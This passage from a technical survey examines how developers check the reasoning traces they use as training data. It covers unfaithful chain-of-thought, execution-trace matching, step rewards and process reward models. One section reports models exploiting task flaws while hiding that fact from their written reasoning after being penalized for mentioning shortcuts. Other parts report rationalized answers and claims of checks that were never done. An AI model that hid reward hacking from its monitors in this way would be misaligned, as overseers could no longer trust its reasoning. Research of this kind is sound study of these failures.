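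The wording might have led the model to recall different facts, which would be an ordinary mistake. Arcuschin and colleagues tested this by looking for pairs in which the model cited the same facts but changed its argument. Among models with enough unfaithful pairs to compare, a median of 18% of those pairs fit this pattern. They also found that the models' internal states partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began. The team calls its evidence for rationalization preliminary.

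The test that gave R1 a rate of 0.37% detects only large, systematic contradictions on short factual questions. A model can answer both questions consistently without describing how it actually reached either answer, so the result does not show that more than 99% of R1's traces are faithful. R1 looked much worse in Anthropic's hint test because that test measures a different failure, which is leaving out something that influenced the answer.

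Opposite questions are easy to write about existing programs. A tester can ask whether a function returns True for an input and then whether it returns False, or whether a program contains a bug and then whether it is free of bugs. A request to write a new program has no obvious opposite, so the method can't test most of the traces used to teach code generation.

### Illogical shortcuts to correct answers

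In a separate experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues examined correct answers, the kind an outcome filter keeps. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, leaving out problems with easily guessed answers. They searched the correct solutions for steps that were essential to the written argument but clearly illogical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged candidate steps, and the researchers reviewed every flagged solution by hand.

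One problem is to find the positive whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. It then tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and concluded "after careful examination of the constraints" that no larger n works. The final answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination.

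About 19% of the correct solutions contained a shortcut of this kind, and models with extended thinking took fewer shortcuts than those without. When the team generated new solutions to problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained one. Sampling more attempts at these problems would therefore produce more shortcuts along with more correct answers.

These solutions are plainly invalid, but it is less clear that they are unfaithful. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that they are, mainly because the strongest models identified the same steps as illogical when asked about them in a separate conversation. But a model may be able to find an error when directed to a step without having recognized it while writing. The model may also have actually generalized from one failed case, in which case the trace accurately records bad reasoning.

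### Judging faithfulness by reading

A developer would prefer to judge each trace by reading it rather than by running experiments. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), Shen, Wang and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 traces by four models on questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. The experts looked for two kinds of unfaithfulness: justifications written for an answer the model had already chosen, and chains of steps that don't connect the question to the answer.

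| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

On these counts, keeping only correct answers would modestly reduce the unfaithful share, from 33% to 23%, but would also discard the 189 faithful traces with wrong answers. More accurate models were not always more faithful. On a set of algebra problems, Qwen2.5-7B got more answers right than Llama 3.1 8B but also had more unfaithful traces.

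The experts saw only the text, so their labels can't establish what produced the answers. The sign of unfaithfulness they recorded most often was a skipped step, which is closer to a flaw in validity. If the teacher had chosen its answer first and then written a complete, tidy argument for it, the experts would probably have labeled the trace "faithful". They agreed closely, but only after discussing disputed traces and discarding those they couldn't resolve.

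### The teacher's own training

The teacher's training affects the results of these tests. Han and colleagues found that a version of MiMo-7B fine-tuned on examples scored 60.1% for faithfulness across all tasks, and that adding reinforcement learning lowered the score to 46.3%. The same addition lowered Olmo-3-7B's score from 61.4% to 50.9%. They point out that the rewards depended mostly on the format and the final answer, so nothing encouraged reasoning that agreed with the answer. But reinforcement learning doesn't always lower faithfulness, since MiMo-7B scored 58.7% after reinforcement learning alone, almost the same as its base version.

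Anthropic found that reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and code first made Claude mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. This is compatible with the RFEval result because disclosing a hint and reasoning consistently after an inserted error are different skills.

Penalizing bad reasoning directly might not solve the problem. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that too much of this pressure taught models to hide their intentions while they continued to exploit flaws in their tasks.

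Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

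The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning. In that run the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them.

Traces from a teacher with this history would look cleaner to an auditor than traces from a teacher that still mentions its shortcuts. A developer can produce a similar effect by having an LLM judge discard every trace that mentions a shortcut. Suppose 1,000 examples contain shortcuts, and the traces for 112 of them (11.2%) don't mention it. The judge might remove the other 888, which is worthwhile, but nobody can find the remaining 112 by reading the reasoning. Hidden tests or direct inspection of the code could still catch some of them.

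### Teachers that return only summaries

Tests that edit the reasoning require the developer to see the teacher's original text and make the teacher continue from an altered version. Developers can do both with an open model, but often can do neither with a closed one.

Developers may accept not seeing a teacher's full reasoning because they can train on summaries instead. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on GPT-5.6 Luna's visible actions and the short summaries that OpenAI returns in place of Luna's full reasoning. The student's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified. The training helped even though nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the summaries matched the reasoning.

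Closed models often have checks, such as digital signatures, that prevent customers from editing the reasoning. When Han and colleagues instead inserted flawed reasoning through the conversation, the models frequently treated it as the user's writing, so the test no longer measured how the models responded to their own steps.

Customers can still plant hints and ask opposite questions, because those tests change only the prompt, but the results are harder to interpret from summaries. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, either the teacher's reasoning didn't mention it or the summary left it out. A summary can also omit mistakes in the original reasoning. An auditor who finds no invalid steps in the summaries therefore learns something about the text the student will train on, but little about how the teacher reached its answers.

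Someone who buys a finished set of traces may not have access to the teacher. If the seller names an open teacher and supplies its exact version, prompts and sampling settings, the buyer can run the tests on a sample of the same problems. Otherwise, the buyer can only check whether the steps are valid.

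## Checking steps against a program's execution

When a reasoning trace describes what an existing program does on a given input, a developer can compare each of its steps with the program's execution trace instead of relying on a reader to judge them. Thakur and colleagues at IBM built a pipeline that automates this comparison and used it to produce 54,000 training examples.

### How IBM's pipeline checks a narrated run

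The pipeline takes a program chosen by Dual Agreement, the vote among candidate programs and tests, and runs it on a test input that should exercise many of its branches and loops. PySnooper, a debugging tool, records each executed line, each change to a variable and the returned value. A script then removes timestamps, file paths and formatting codes, which shortens the record by about 40%.

Next, Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, describes the run in plain language. Its prompt contains the program, the record, the input and the output. The instructions are to explain how the input leads to the output, to summarize loops instead of going through every pass, and to mention the output only near the end. A second prompt is used to have the model reason backward from the output to work out the input.

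The narrator can still misdescribe the run, so the pipeline checks every sentence. A language model first lists the variable names, values and control-flow terms (such as "else branch") that the sentence mentions. A matching algorithm then looks for each item in the record, starting from a pointer that marks how far the narration has got. It accepts an item if at least one of these conditions holds:

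- One of the next 15 steps in the record contains the variable change or value.
- The value is already part of the program's state at the pointer.

After a match, the pointer moves forward. The pipeline discards the whole narration if any item meets neither condition or if the final answer differs from the recorded one.

Thakur and colleagues illustrate the matching with a binary search, which looks for a target in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The program is essentially this:

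```python
def binary_search(arr, target):
    lo, hi = 0, len(arr) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if arr[mid] == target:
            return mid
        elif arr[mid] < target:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

The input is the list [1, 3, 5, 7] with 5 as the target. The record has 18 steps, including these:

| Step | Recorded event |
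|---|---|
| 5 | hi becomes 3 |
| 8 | mid becomes 1 |
| 10 | arr[1] < 5 is true |
| 12 | lo becomes 2 |
| 15 | mid becomes 2 |
| 16 | arr[2] == 5 is true |
| 17 | The program reaches "return mid" |
| 18 | The function returns 2 |

The pointer is at step 5 when the algorithm checks a sentence of the narration stating that mid is 1 on the first pass and that arr[1] is 3, which is less than 5, so lo becomes 2. The algorithm finds the value of mid at step 8, the comparison at step 10 and the new value of lo at step 12, so it accepts the sentence and moves the pointer there.

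The narration then correctly gives mid as 2 and arr[2] as 5, which moves the pointer to step 16. According to the next sentence, the program takes the else branch and sets hi to 1 because 5 is neither greater nor less than 5. But the rest of the record contains no else branch, and hi is still 3, so the pipeline discards the narration.

The pipeline rejected about 30% of the narrations, even though the narrator had the full record. Some of the rejected narrations had wrong final answers, so an ordinary outcome filter would also have removed them. The binary search narration, which ends by returning −1, is one example. Thakur and colleagues do not report how many narrations gave the right answer and failed only the matching, so the 30% figure doesn't show how much the matching adds to an outcome filter.

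The algorithm may also reject true sentences. Suppose a loop adds the numbers from 1 to 10, and the narrator, following its instructions, writes only that the total reaches 55. The loop takes well over 15 recorded steps, so the algorithm could fail to find the 55.

### Errors that the matching misses

The algorithm checks that values and events appear in the record, but not that one follows from another. If a narrator wrote "arr[1] = 3 is odd, so lo becomes 2", the sentence would probably pass because both values are in the record, even though the program never tests whether a number is odd.

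A false sentence can also pass because its value matches at the wrong time. For example, "On the second pass, mid is still 1" is false, but it meets the second condition when the pointer is at step 12, because the second pass hasn't started and mid is still 1.

Backward reasoning is especially vulnerable because the narrator has to present something it has already read in the record as a deduction. In one of Thakur and colleagues' examples, the function parallel_sort splits a list into chunks, sorts the chunks in separate threads, joins them and sorts the result. Given [−2, 3, −1, 0] and two threads, it returns [−2, −1, 0, 3]. The backward narration starts from this sorted list, states that the list before the final sort was [−2, 3, −1, 0], and then recovers the exact input, although the sorted list doesn't determine the earlier order.

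Every value in that narration matches the run, but nobody could deduce the input from the output. Sorting discards the original order, so all 24 orderings of the four numbers give the same output, whether the function uses one, two or four threads. The narrator picked the right ordering because the record of the run begins with it. Comparing the narration with the run can't expose this answer-conditioned reasoning, because the comparison checks the values and not the inference.

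Training on backward narrations still helped on some tests. Thakur and colleagues used CruxEval, which asks models to predict either a short Python function's output for a given input or an input that produces a given output, and LiveCodeBench-Exec, which asks only for outputs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 47.5% at predicting inputs before training, 59.8% after training on forward narrations, and 61.2% after training on backward narrations alone. On LiveCodeBench-Exec, backward narrations brought it only to 57.5%, compared with 67.0% for forward ones. Training on both kinds gave 61.9% at predicting inputs and 68.2% on LiveCodeBench-Exec.

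### How much of the gain comes from checking

Thakur and colleagues compared their full method with several simpler ones, using the same student and a set of 25,000 problems.

| Method | LiveCodeBench-Exec | CruxEval, outputs | CruxEval, inputs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.3% | 45.3% | 47.5% | 62.0% |
| No training, three worked examples in the prompt | 48.1% | 47.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% |
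| Answers only, without reasoning | 52.7% | 50.2% | 51.3% | 69.0% |
| Model-written reasoning chosen by an LLM judge | 59.3% | 54.1% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| Minimal execution | 62.1% | 55.8% | 57.2% | 77.0% |
| Full method | 68.2% | 59.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% |

For the judged reasoning, a model wrote several explanations of each program without seeing it run, and the judge picked the best. Minimal execution uses narrated runs, but it has only one candidate program and one test per problem, so there is no vote.

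Thakur and colleagues conclude that grounding the reasoning in execution matters most, citing the 8.9-point gap between judged reasoning and the full method on LiveCodeBench-Exec. But the full method differs from judged reasoning in several ways. It gives its narrator the run, discards some narrations with the matching algorithm, and selects programs with Dual Agreement. Minimal execution, which uses narrated runs, scored 2.8 points above judged reasoning, and the full method added another 6.1. On these figures, choosing better programs and tests may have contributed more than recording the runs.

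Thakur and colleagues attribute the 6.1 points to the possibility that a lone program may be wrong, which makes its record unreliable. This is probably only part of the explanation, because a faulty program's record still accurately describes what that program does, and output prediction requires nothing more. A faulty program could, however, do harm by contradicting the task description in its training example. Minimal execution also involves no choice of tests, so its inputs may exercise less of each program.

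The ablation can't show whether discarding the mismatched narrations helped. That would require comparing a student trained on all the narrations with correct answers to one trained on only those that also pass the matching, and the six conditions don't include this comparison.

A comparison of three training sets doesn't show the effect of verification, because all three had passed the same checks. The largest set has 54,000 examples. A second, with 25,000, keeps only problems that the student failed before training, and a third, with 18,000, keeps only medium and hard ones. IBM's Granite-3.3-8B scored 44.9% on LiveCodeBench-Exec after training on the 25,000 examples and 34.1% after training on all 54,000. This suggests that Granite gained from leaving out problems it could already solve, though Thakur and colleagues take it as evidence that verifiability matters far more than volume. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B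 scored between 66.5% and 67.0% whichever set it was trained on.

The evidence that training made the student's reasoning more consistent is also weak. Thakur and colleagues measured how well the agreement between a student's steps and its answer separates right answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher on agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC rose from 0.502 before training to 0.567 after, where 0.5 is chance. They also found that the trained student's explanations contain a much wider variety of variable names and values, which makes the explanations more specific but not necessarily more accurate.

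### Training on runs without checking every step

Models were already learning to reason about execution before IBM's pipeline, and the usual reference points are two systems from 2024, NExT and SemCoder. NExT used recorded runs for program repair. SemCoder trained on a teacher's explanations of code and checked only the final outputs. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on SemCoder's data, which raised the model's average on seven measures of code reasoning from 60.8% to 63.2%.

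Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, took the first half of IBM's approach without the second. They recorded runs of Python programs for mathematics, logic and science problems, and had Qwen3-32B retell about 15,000 of them as natural reasoning. They do not describe checking each narration against its record. (The comparison table in the published version of Thakur and colleagues' paper credits them with such a check, but its text states that they did none.)

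Jung and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 check 200 random examples for errors. It judged the intermediate reasoning correct in 91.5% of them, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 95%. They also had the same narrator explain programs without seeing a run, as in the earlier method CodeI/O. That reasoning was correct in only 73.0% of cases, although 87.3% of the final outputs were right. One of these explanations listed the arrangements of the letters h, r and f incorrectly but still ended with the correct output.

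If the two CodeI/O percentages describe the same kind of example, they imply that at least 14.3% of the explanations had a correct output but flawed reasoning. That is about one in six of the explanations an outcome filter would keep. Showing the model a record of the program's execution before it writes the explanation reduces the problem considerably, but the corresponding minimum for Jung and colleagues' own narrations is still 6.8%.

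Jung and colleagues' 8.5% error rate is also much lower than IBM's 30% rejection rate. They used a larger narrator and different programs, and o3 may have missed errors, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference makes it more likely that IBM's algorithm rejects many sound narrations.

Training on the narrated runs helped the student modestly. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.5% across seven tests of code, mathematics and general reasoning, compared with 56.9% after training on CodeI/O and 56.7% without further training. Training on the raw records instead cut the average to 36.4%, which explains why developers have a model turn the records into prose.

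Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, used narrated runs on a far larger scale. They had Qwen3-32B narrate recorded runs of about 30 million Python functions, many with several inputs, and kept a narration if its predicted output matched the real one. This outcome filter left about 80 million narrations. Adding them to the student models' training data raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for predicting outputs on CruxEval from 48.5% to 75.5%, and a three-billion-parameter model's score from 37.5% to 68.0%.

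That 27-point gain is almost twice the 14.4 points that Thakur and colleagues report for outputs on the same benchmark. It shows that a student can learn to predict outputs very well from narrations whose individual steps nobody has checked. The comparison doesn't show that step checks are useless, because the students differ and Maimon and colleagues had thousands of times more data. Much of the advantage from the narrations disappears when the student then practises output prediction with reinforcement learning. After that stage, the 7-billion-parameter student trained on the narrations scored 79.7% on outputs of contest programs from LiveCodeBench, and the one trained without them scored 75.7%.

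Maimon and colleagues then used the skill to check new code. Without running any code, their largest model writes a program, predicts what it will print on the public tests, and revises the program if the predictions look wrong. On one set of contest problems, this raised the share of programs that passed the hidden tests from 57.8% to 63.2%.

### Comparing intermediate values before training

*Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and university researchers, also checks intermediate results. Qwen2.5-72B first traced the code by itself and wrote the successive states of the code's variables in a structured list. For algorithmic tasks, a script then compared the whole list with logs of a real run and discarded examples that didn't match. IBM's pipeline uses the reverse order, with the narrator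 reading the record of a run before retelling it.

A match is better evidence of sound reasoning here than in IBM's pipeline, because the model hasn't seen the record and can't copy values from it. It has to work them out or guess them, and a long sequence of states is hard to guess. The model also fails more often without the record, so Chen and colleagues sampled five attempts per task.

However, the script compares only the structured list, not the sentences around it, so a wrong explanation of a correct state would pass. For mathematical problems, which make up 1.17 million of the 2.6 million examples, the check covers only the final result, so almost half of the collection went through an ordinary outcome filter.

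Further pretraining on the collection raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on nine mathematics benchmarks from 57.4% to 64.8%. Chen and colleagues also trained a coding model in two stages and compared their data with alternatives for the first stage. On LiveCodeBench output prediction, the model scored 35.5% with their data, 17.6% with CodeI/O data and 29.8% without a first stage. On grade-school mathematics, it scored slightly higher with ordinary written solutions (82.1%) than with their data (80.8%). None of these comparisons keeps the explanations that failed the state check, so the effect of the check is unknown here too.

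*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to problems that contain no code. Its system, MIMIC, rewrites problems from the contest site Codeforces as everyday word problems. A Qwen3 model tried to write code, often a remembered template, in 38.7% of cases with the original contest statements but only 0.7% with the rewritten ones. MIMIC inserts probes into an accepted solution, runs it on the numbers in the word problem, and records the intermediate values. A language model then writes reasoning based on those values.

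Fine-tuning on MIMIC's examples raised Qwen3-4B from 58.9% to 61.6% on six general reasoning benchmarks and from 64.2% to 65.0% on four mathematical ones. Zhang and colleagues also report large advantages over Chain of Execution, but that comparison is unreliable because the scores they list for Chain of Execution are identical to the ones they list elsewhere for training on raw Codeforces problems.

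### Rewarding correct steps during training

The checks so far apply to text a teacher wrote. Reinforcement learning makes it possible to check the student's own steps during training and reward the correct ones.

In Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, a language model first adds print statements to each program. The student reads the altered program and, at every print statement, writes some reasoning and then the value it expects to see. A Python interpreter supplies the real values. The student earns a point for each match, with extra credit for a correct value when the later ones are also correct:

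credit for step i = rᵢ × (1 + average of r over the later steps)

Here rᵢ is 1 if the value at step i is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correct value counts twice as much when everything after it is correct as when everything after it is wrong. This credit is one part of the training signal. The rest depends on how the student's steps and final answer compare with those of other attempts at the same problem.

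The reward does not depend on the reasoning between the values, so a student can write a false explanation, follow it with the right value and still get the full reward. Wang and colleagues also forbid print statements inside loops to keep the traces short, and they exclude programs that print more than ten lines. Nearly all of the binary search above happens inside the loop, so the print statements would show little besides the starting values. The check would miss the false claim about the else branch unless it changed the answer.

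Tang and colleagues' ExecVerify turns the record into quiz questions. It asks the student which statement the program executes next, or what value and type a variable has at a certain point. With their settings, the reward simplifies to

R = (1 if the final output is right, otherwise 0) + (share of questions answered correctly)

A correct output earns the student 1 point, and answering every question correctly earns another, so a student that predicts the output and answers six of ten questions correctly earns 1.6. A student that gets the output wrong can still earn 1 by answering every question correctly. The questions are separate from the student's reasoning about the output, so the reward can improve the student's knowledge of the run without checking the trace it writes.

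MIMIC's version credits the student for the share of the recorded intermediate values it reaches. The table compares all three step rewards with a reward for the final answer alone.

| System and measure | Final answer only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| StepCodeReasoner, intermediate values on CruxEval | 66.3% | 80.7% |
| StepCodeReasoner, final outputs on CruxEval | 84.5% | 91.6% |
| ExecVerify, average of seven code reasoning measures | 76.3% | 80.8% |
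| ExecVerify, inputs on CruxEval | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| MIMIC, average of six general reasoning benchmarks | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| MIMIC, average of four mathematics benchmarks | 69.4% | 70.5% |

The first two rows show that right answers can follow wrong steps. With a reward for the final answer only, 33.7% of the student's intermediate values were wrong, but only 15.5% of its final outputs were. Unless the failed examples had unusually many print statements, more than half of the wrong values must have come from examples with the right output. Step rewards lowered the share of wrong intermediate values to 19.3%.

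Much of StepCodeReasoner's improvement seems to come from having print statements at test time, which make it state intermediate values before answering. When Wang and colleagues removed the print statements and asked for the answer directly, the student's CruxEval average fell from 91.1% to 84.8%. CodeReasoner, an earlier model of the same size that learned from final answers only, scores 86.0%.

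More than two thirds of ExecVerify's gain also comes from a single measure, predicting the path that execution takes, which rose from 51.4% to 73.0%. That task closely resembles the quiz question about the next statement. Output prediction on CruxEval rose by only 2.1 points, and input prediction got worse. Input prediction is the only task for which Tang and colleagues wrote no quiz questions, because several inputs can give the same output. They reward any input that produces the right output when the program runs. This avoids the false certainty of IBM's parallel_sort narration, because the student is not rewarded for claiming that only one input was possible.

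Most of MIMIC's improvement on general reasoning benchmarks comes from GPQA, a science benchmark, where the score rose from 42.6% to 48.5%. Its step reward beat two process reward models, which are trained to score reasoning steps and averaged 61.4% and 62.1% on the same benchmarks. MIMIC's recorded values are exact, but they come from one solution, so a student model that solves a word problem by a different valid method may never produce them and could lose credit for sound reasoning.

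### Claims that a run cannot settle

An execution trace shows what one program did on one input. The binary search trace, for example, proves that mid was 1 on the first pass and that the function returned 2. Many steps in a programmer's reasoning are not about what happened in a single run.

Some claims cover every input. Suppose a trace states that binary_search returns the first position of the target. That is true for [1, 3, 5, 7], which contains each number once. But when the target is 5 and the list is [5, 5, 5], the function looks at the middle first and returns 1 instead of 0. A developer who ran that input would catch the error. More runs make finding a counterexample more likely, but no number of successful runs proves that the claim always holds. The same applies to invariants, which are conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop. For example, a trace might claim that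 if the target is in the list, some copy of it always lies between lo and hi. Showing that this holds for every sorted list takes a proof.

A single run also cannot establish a complexity bound. The recorded search took two passes on a list of four numbers. Two is both the base-2 logarithm of four and half of four, so the run fits both the correct claim that the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the list's length and the false claim that it grows in proportion to the length. Timing the program on longer lists would rule out the false claim but would not prove the correct one.

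A record also leaves out the reasons for a program's design. It can show that the program halved its search range, but not why a programmer should choose binary search over checking every element, or whether the task guarantees a sorted list. A programmer has to settle those questions before writing the program. For the same reason, a narrated run leaves out the search for a solution. It follows the finished program from input to output, and doesn't show a programmer trying an approach, finding it too slow and starting again. A student that trains only on narrated runs therefore practices following programs but gets no practice at finding them.

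Practical limits narrow the coverage further. Wang and colleagues say their method doesn't suit programs that read files, use a network or run several tasks at once. Maimon and colleagues leave out runs with more than 10,000 recorded events, and Chen and colleagues discard explanations longer than about 8,000 tokens. These cut-offs keep the data manageable, but they remove the long runs, where a model has the most chances to go wrong.

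Learning to follow programs seems to help a little with writing them. Thakur and colleagues' student model improved from 62.0% to 81.5% on HumanEval, but it started as a base model without instruction tuning, and training on bare answers had already brought it to 69.0%. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 88.4% in Tang and colleagues' tests. StepCodeReasoner started from that version and reached 90.1%. ExecVerify followed its quiz questions with a second round of reinforcement learning on writing code, and averaged 57.1% over nine coding measures, compared with 54.9% when the first round rewarded only final answers.

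When the task is to write new code, a developer can still check part of the trace by running the program. Teacher models often test an idea by walking through a sample input, and a script could compare that walkthrough with a real run of the finished program. The developer would need another way to check the arguments for choosing the algorithm, for its correctness on all inputs and for its speed.

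## Checking steps that cannot be executed

When a recorded run can't show whether a step is valid, developers can train a model to score the step, prompt a general language model to judge it, or translate it into a form that a computer can verify. All three methods make mistakes, and a small error rate per step can add up to a large one over a whole trace.

### Process reward models

A process reward model takes a problem and a solution up to a given step as input, and estimates the probability that the step is right. Training one requires many labelled steps.

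For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), OpenAI had people label the steps in a GPT-4-based model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first negative one. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Before starting, each labeller had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

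PRM800K contains few examples of the errors that an outcome filter misses, which are invalid steps in solutions that reach the correct answer. To get more information from each label, the team mostly chose solutions that its current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach a correct answer. The main evaluation doesn't measure invalid steps either, because it checks only final answers. The process reward model chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and its choice had the right final answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems.

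In a smaller but more relevant experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained small models to give a whole solution a single score. Some were trained on labels from checking the final answer, and others on labels from the large process reward model, based on whether every step was right. The models trained on the process reward model's labels were noticeably better. The researchers think this is because the large model more accurately labels solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

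### Labels from completed solutions

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a model called the completer takes the solution up to that point and finishes it N times. The step then gets one of two labels:

hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

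soft label = (number of completions that reach the correct answer) / N

Suppose a trace about the 12-metre fence with posts every 3 metres contains the false step that the fence has five gaps. Of eight completions from that step, six might add one for the last post and give the wrong answer, 6. Another might notice the mistake and correctly answer 5, and the last might also answer 5 because it assumes that posts and gaps are equal in number. Two of the eight answers are correct, so the soft label is 0.25. The hard label is 1 because at least one is correct, so the false step counts as good.

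These labels apply the outcome filter to every step and have the same weakness. They measure whether the completer can still reach the answer, not whether the step is true. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) takes it as an axiom that a wrong step always leads to a wrong answer, which would make the two equivalent. But if that were true, no example that passed an outcome filter could contain an invalid step.

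The problem is worst for the traces that passed the filter, which are the ones a developer wants to check. Every step in these traces already has one continuation that reached the right answer, which is the rest of the trace. A completer as capable as the teacher will often find another.

Let q be the chance that a completion from a wrong step reaches the right answer. The chance that the step gets a good hard label is

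1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With q = 10%, that probability is 34% for four completions, 57% for eight and more than 99% for 64. *Math-Shepherd* compared hard labels with the team's own labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and became less accurate with more, which the paper attributes to false positives. Using fewer completions makes the opposite error more likely. On a hard problem, a valid step may also have only a 10% chance of leading to the answer, and eight completions would then label it bad 43% of the time.

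Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found both errors in *SCAN*, using solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. The completer's labels tended to place the first error too early on problems where it was weak, and too late where it was strong, because it repaired errors. For their own training set, they took solutions with right answers to problems the model usually solves and used them as positive examples without checking the steps. They had found few errors in such solutions, and checking a ten-step solution with eight completions per step would take 80 completions. A 200-step reasoning trace would need 1,600.

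### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench, the benchmark that Ding and colleagues used, contains 3,400 mathematics solutions labelled by people. A checker has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The checker's F1 score combines its accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team trained process reward models on different kinds of labels and compared them on this benchmark. The last column shows how often the reward model's pick from eight solutions had the right final answer.

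| Source of the step labels | Training examples | F1 on ProcessBench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge, the same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best results on ProcessBench with the least data. But a developer who looked only at final answers would have preferred the Qwen team's completion labels. None of the four models picked right answers more often than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

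The team also reported results for 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step, which an outcome filter lets through. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the wrong step in only 19 of them (4%), while the same base model trained on human labels found it in 174 (33%). These counts are calculated from the percentages the team gives for each part of the benchmark.

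Completion labels are more useful when a second method confirms them. Zhang and colleagues kept a training solution only if the completions and an LLM judge agreed on where the first error was, which removed about 60% of the data. Of their final models, trained on the remaining data, the one with 7 billion parameters found the wrong step in 290 of the 521 flawed solutions (56%), and the one with 72 billion found it in 342 (66%).

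### Process reward models for code

Most process supervision for code scores pieces of the program rather than the reasoning that precedes it. *FunPRM* (2026), for example, treats each function as a step. *RM-RF* (2026) reviews earlier methods, including labelling each line of a program by compiling altered versions of it. *ReCode* (2025) is closer to what a developer of training data needs because it rewards the reasoning itself. It also introduces a test of whether reward models can judge the intermediate steps of solutions to LiveCodeBench problems.

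There are also few step-level reward models for code available to download. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) found two, but neither had all three of released weights, a declared licence and evidence that it could score steps in function completion, so the paper used a mathematics model on Python instead.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a rare measure of how accurately a process reward model judges reasoning about code. The task is to read a faulty program and write a test that exposes the fault. On steps with human-verified labels, the reward model was right 77.1% of the time, with 80.8% precision and 78.6% recall. If valid steps are the positive class, the model wrongly rejects about 21% of valid steps and accepts about 25% of invalid ones.

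### LLM judges on code

A developer can also prompt a general model to judge the reasoning instead of training a checker. In mathematics, this already worked well in early 2025 if the judge was a reasoning model. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, their own best process reward model scored 78.3, and GPT-4o scored 61.9.

Judging reasoning about code has proved harder. Li and colleagues ran three existing evaluation methods (ReCEval, SocREval and CaSE) on CodeRQ-Bench, their set of 732 human-labelled traces. They counted a score in the upper half of a method's range as approval. The methods approved flawed traces 709 times and rejected sound ones 360 times. Assuming each method scored every trace once, they approved 63% of the flawed traces and 66% of the sound ones, so their approval was almost no help in telling the two apart.

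GPT-5.2 diagnosed the misjudgements and sorted them by cause into five groups, which can overlap. The researchers reviewed 65 of its diagnoses and accepted 61.

| Cause | Missed errors | False alarms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check against outside evidence | 85% | 15% | CaSE and SocREval approved the plan that misuses logging.shutdown(), though Python's documentation rules it out |
| No allowance for a vague task | 77% | 23% | A task asks for "some" settings of the language R, and the trace invents specific ones |
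| Comparison with the judge's own solution | 97% | 3% | The trace and SocREval's own solution both assume that a "silenced" argument is one set to False |
| Unreliable combination of step scores | 25% | 75% | CaSE gave zeros to two section headings and so rejected a correct trace |
| Misreading of code | 9% | 91% | ReCEval gave a correct plan for parsing a version number 0.21 out of 1 |

The first three causes matter most for training data because they mostly let bad traces through. A judge that writes its own solution first is especially risky if it belongs to the same model family as the teacher, since the two may make the same mistakes.

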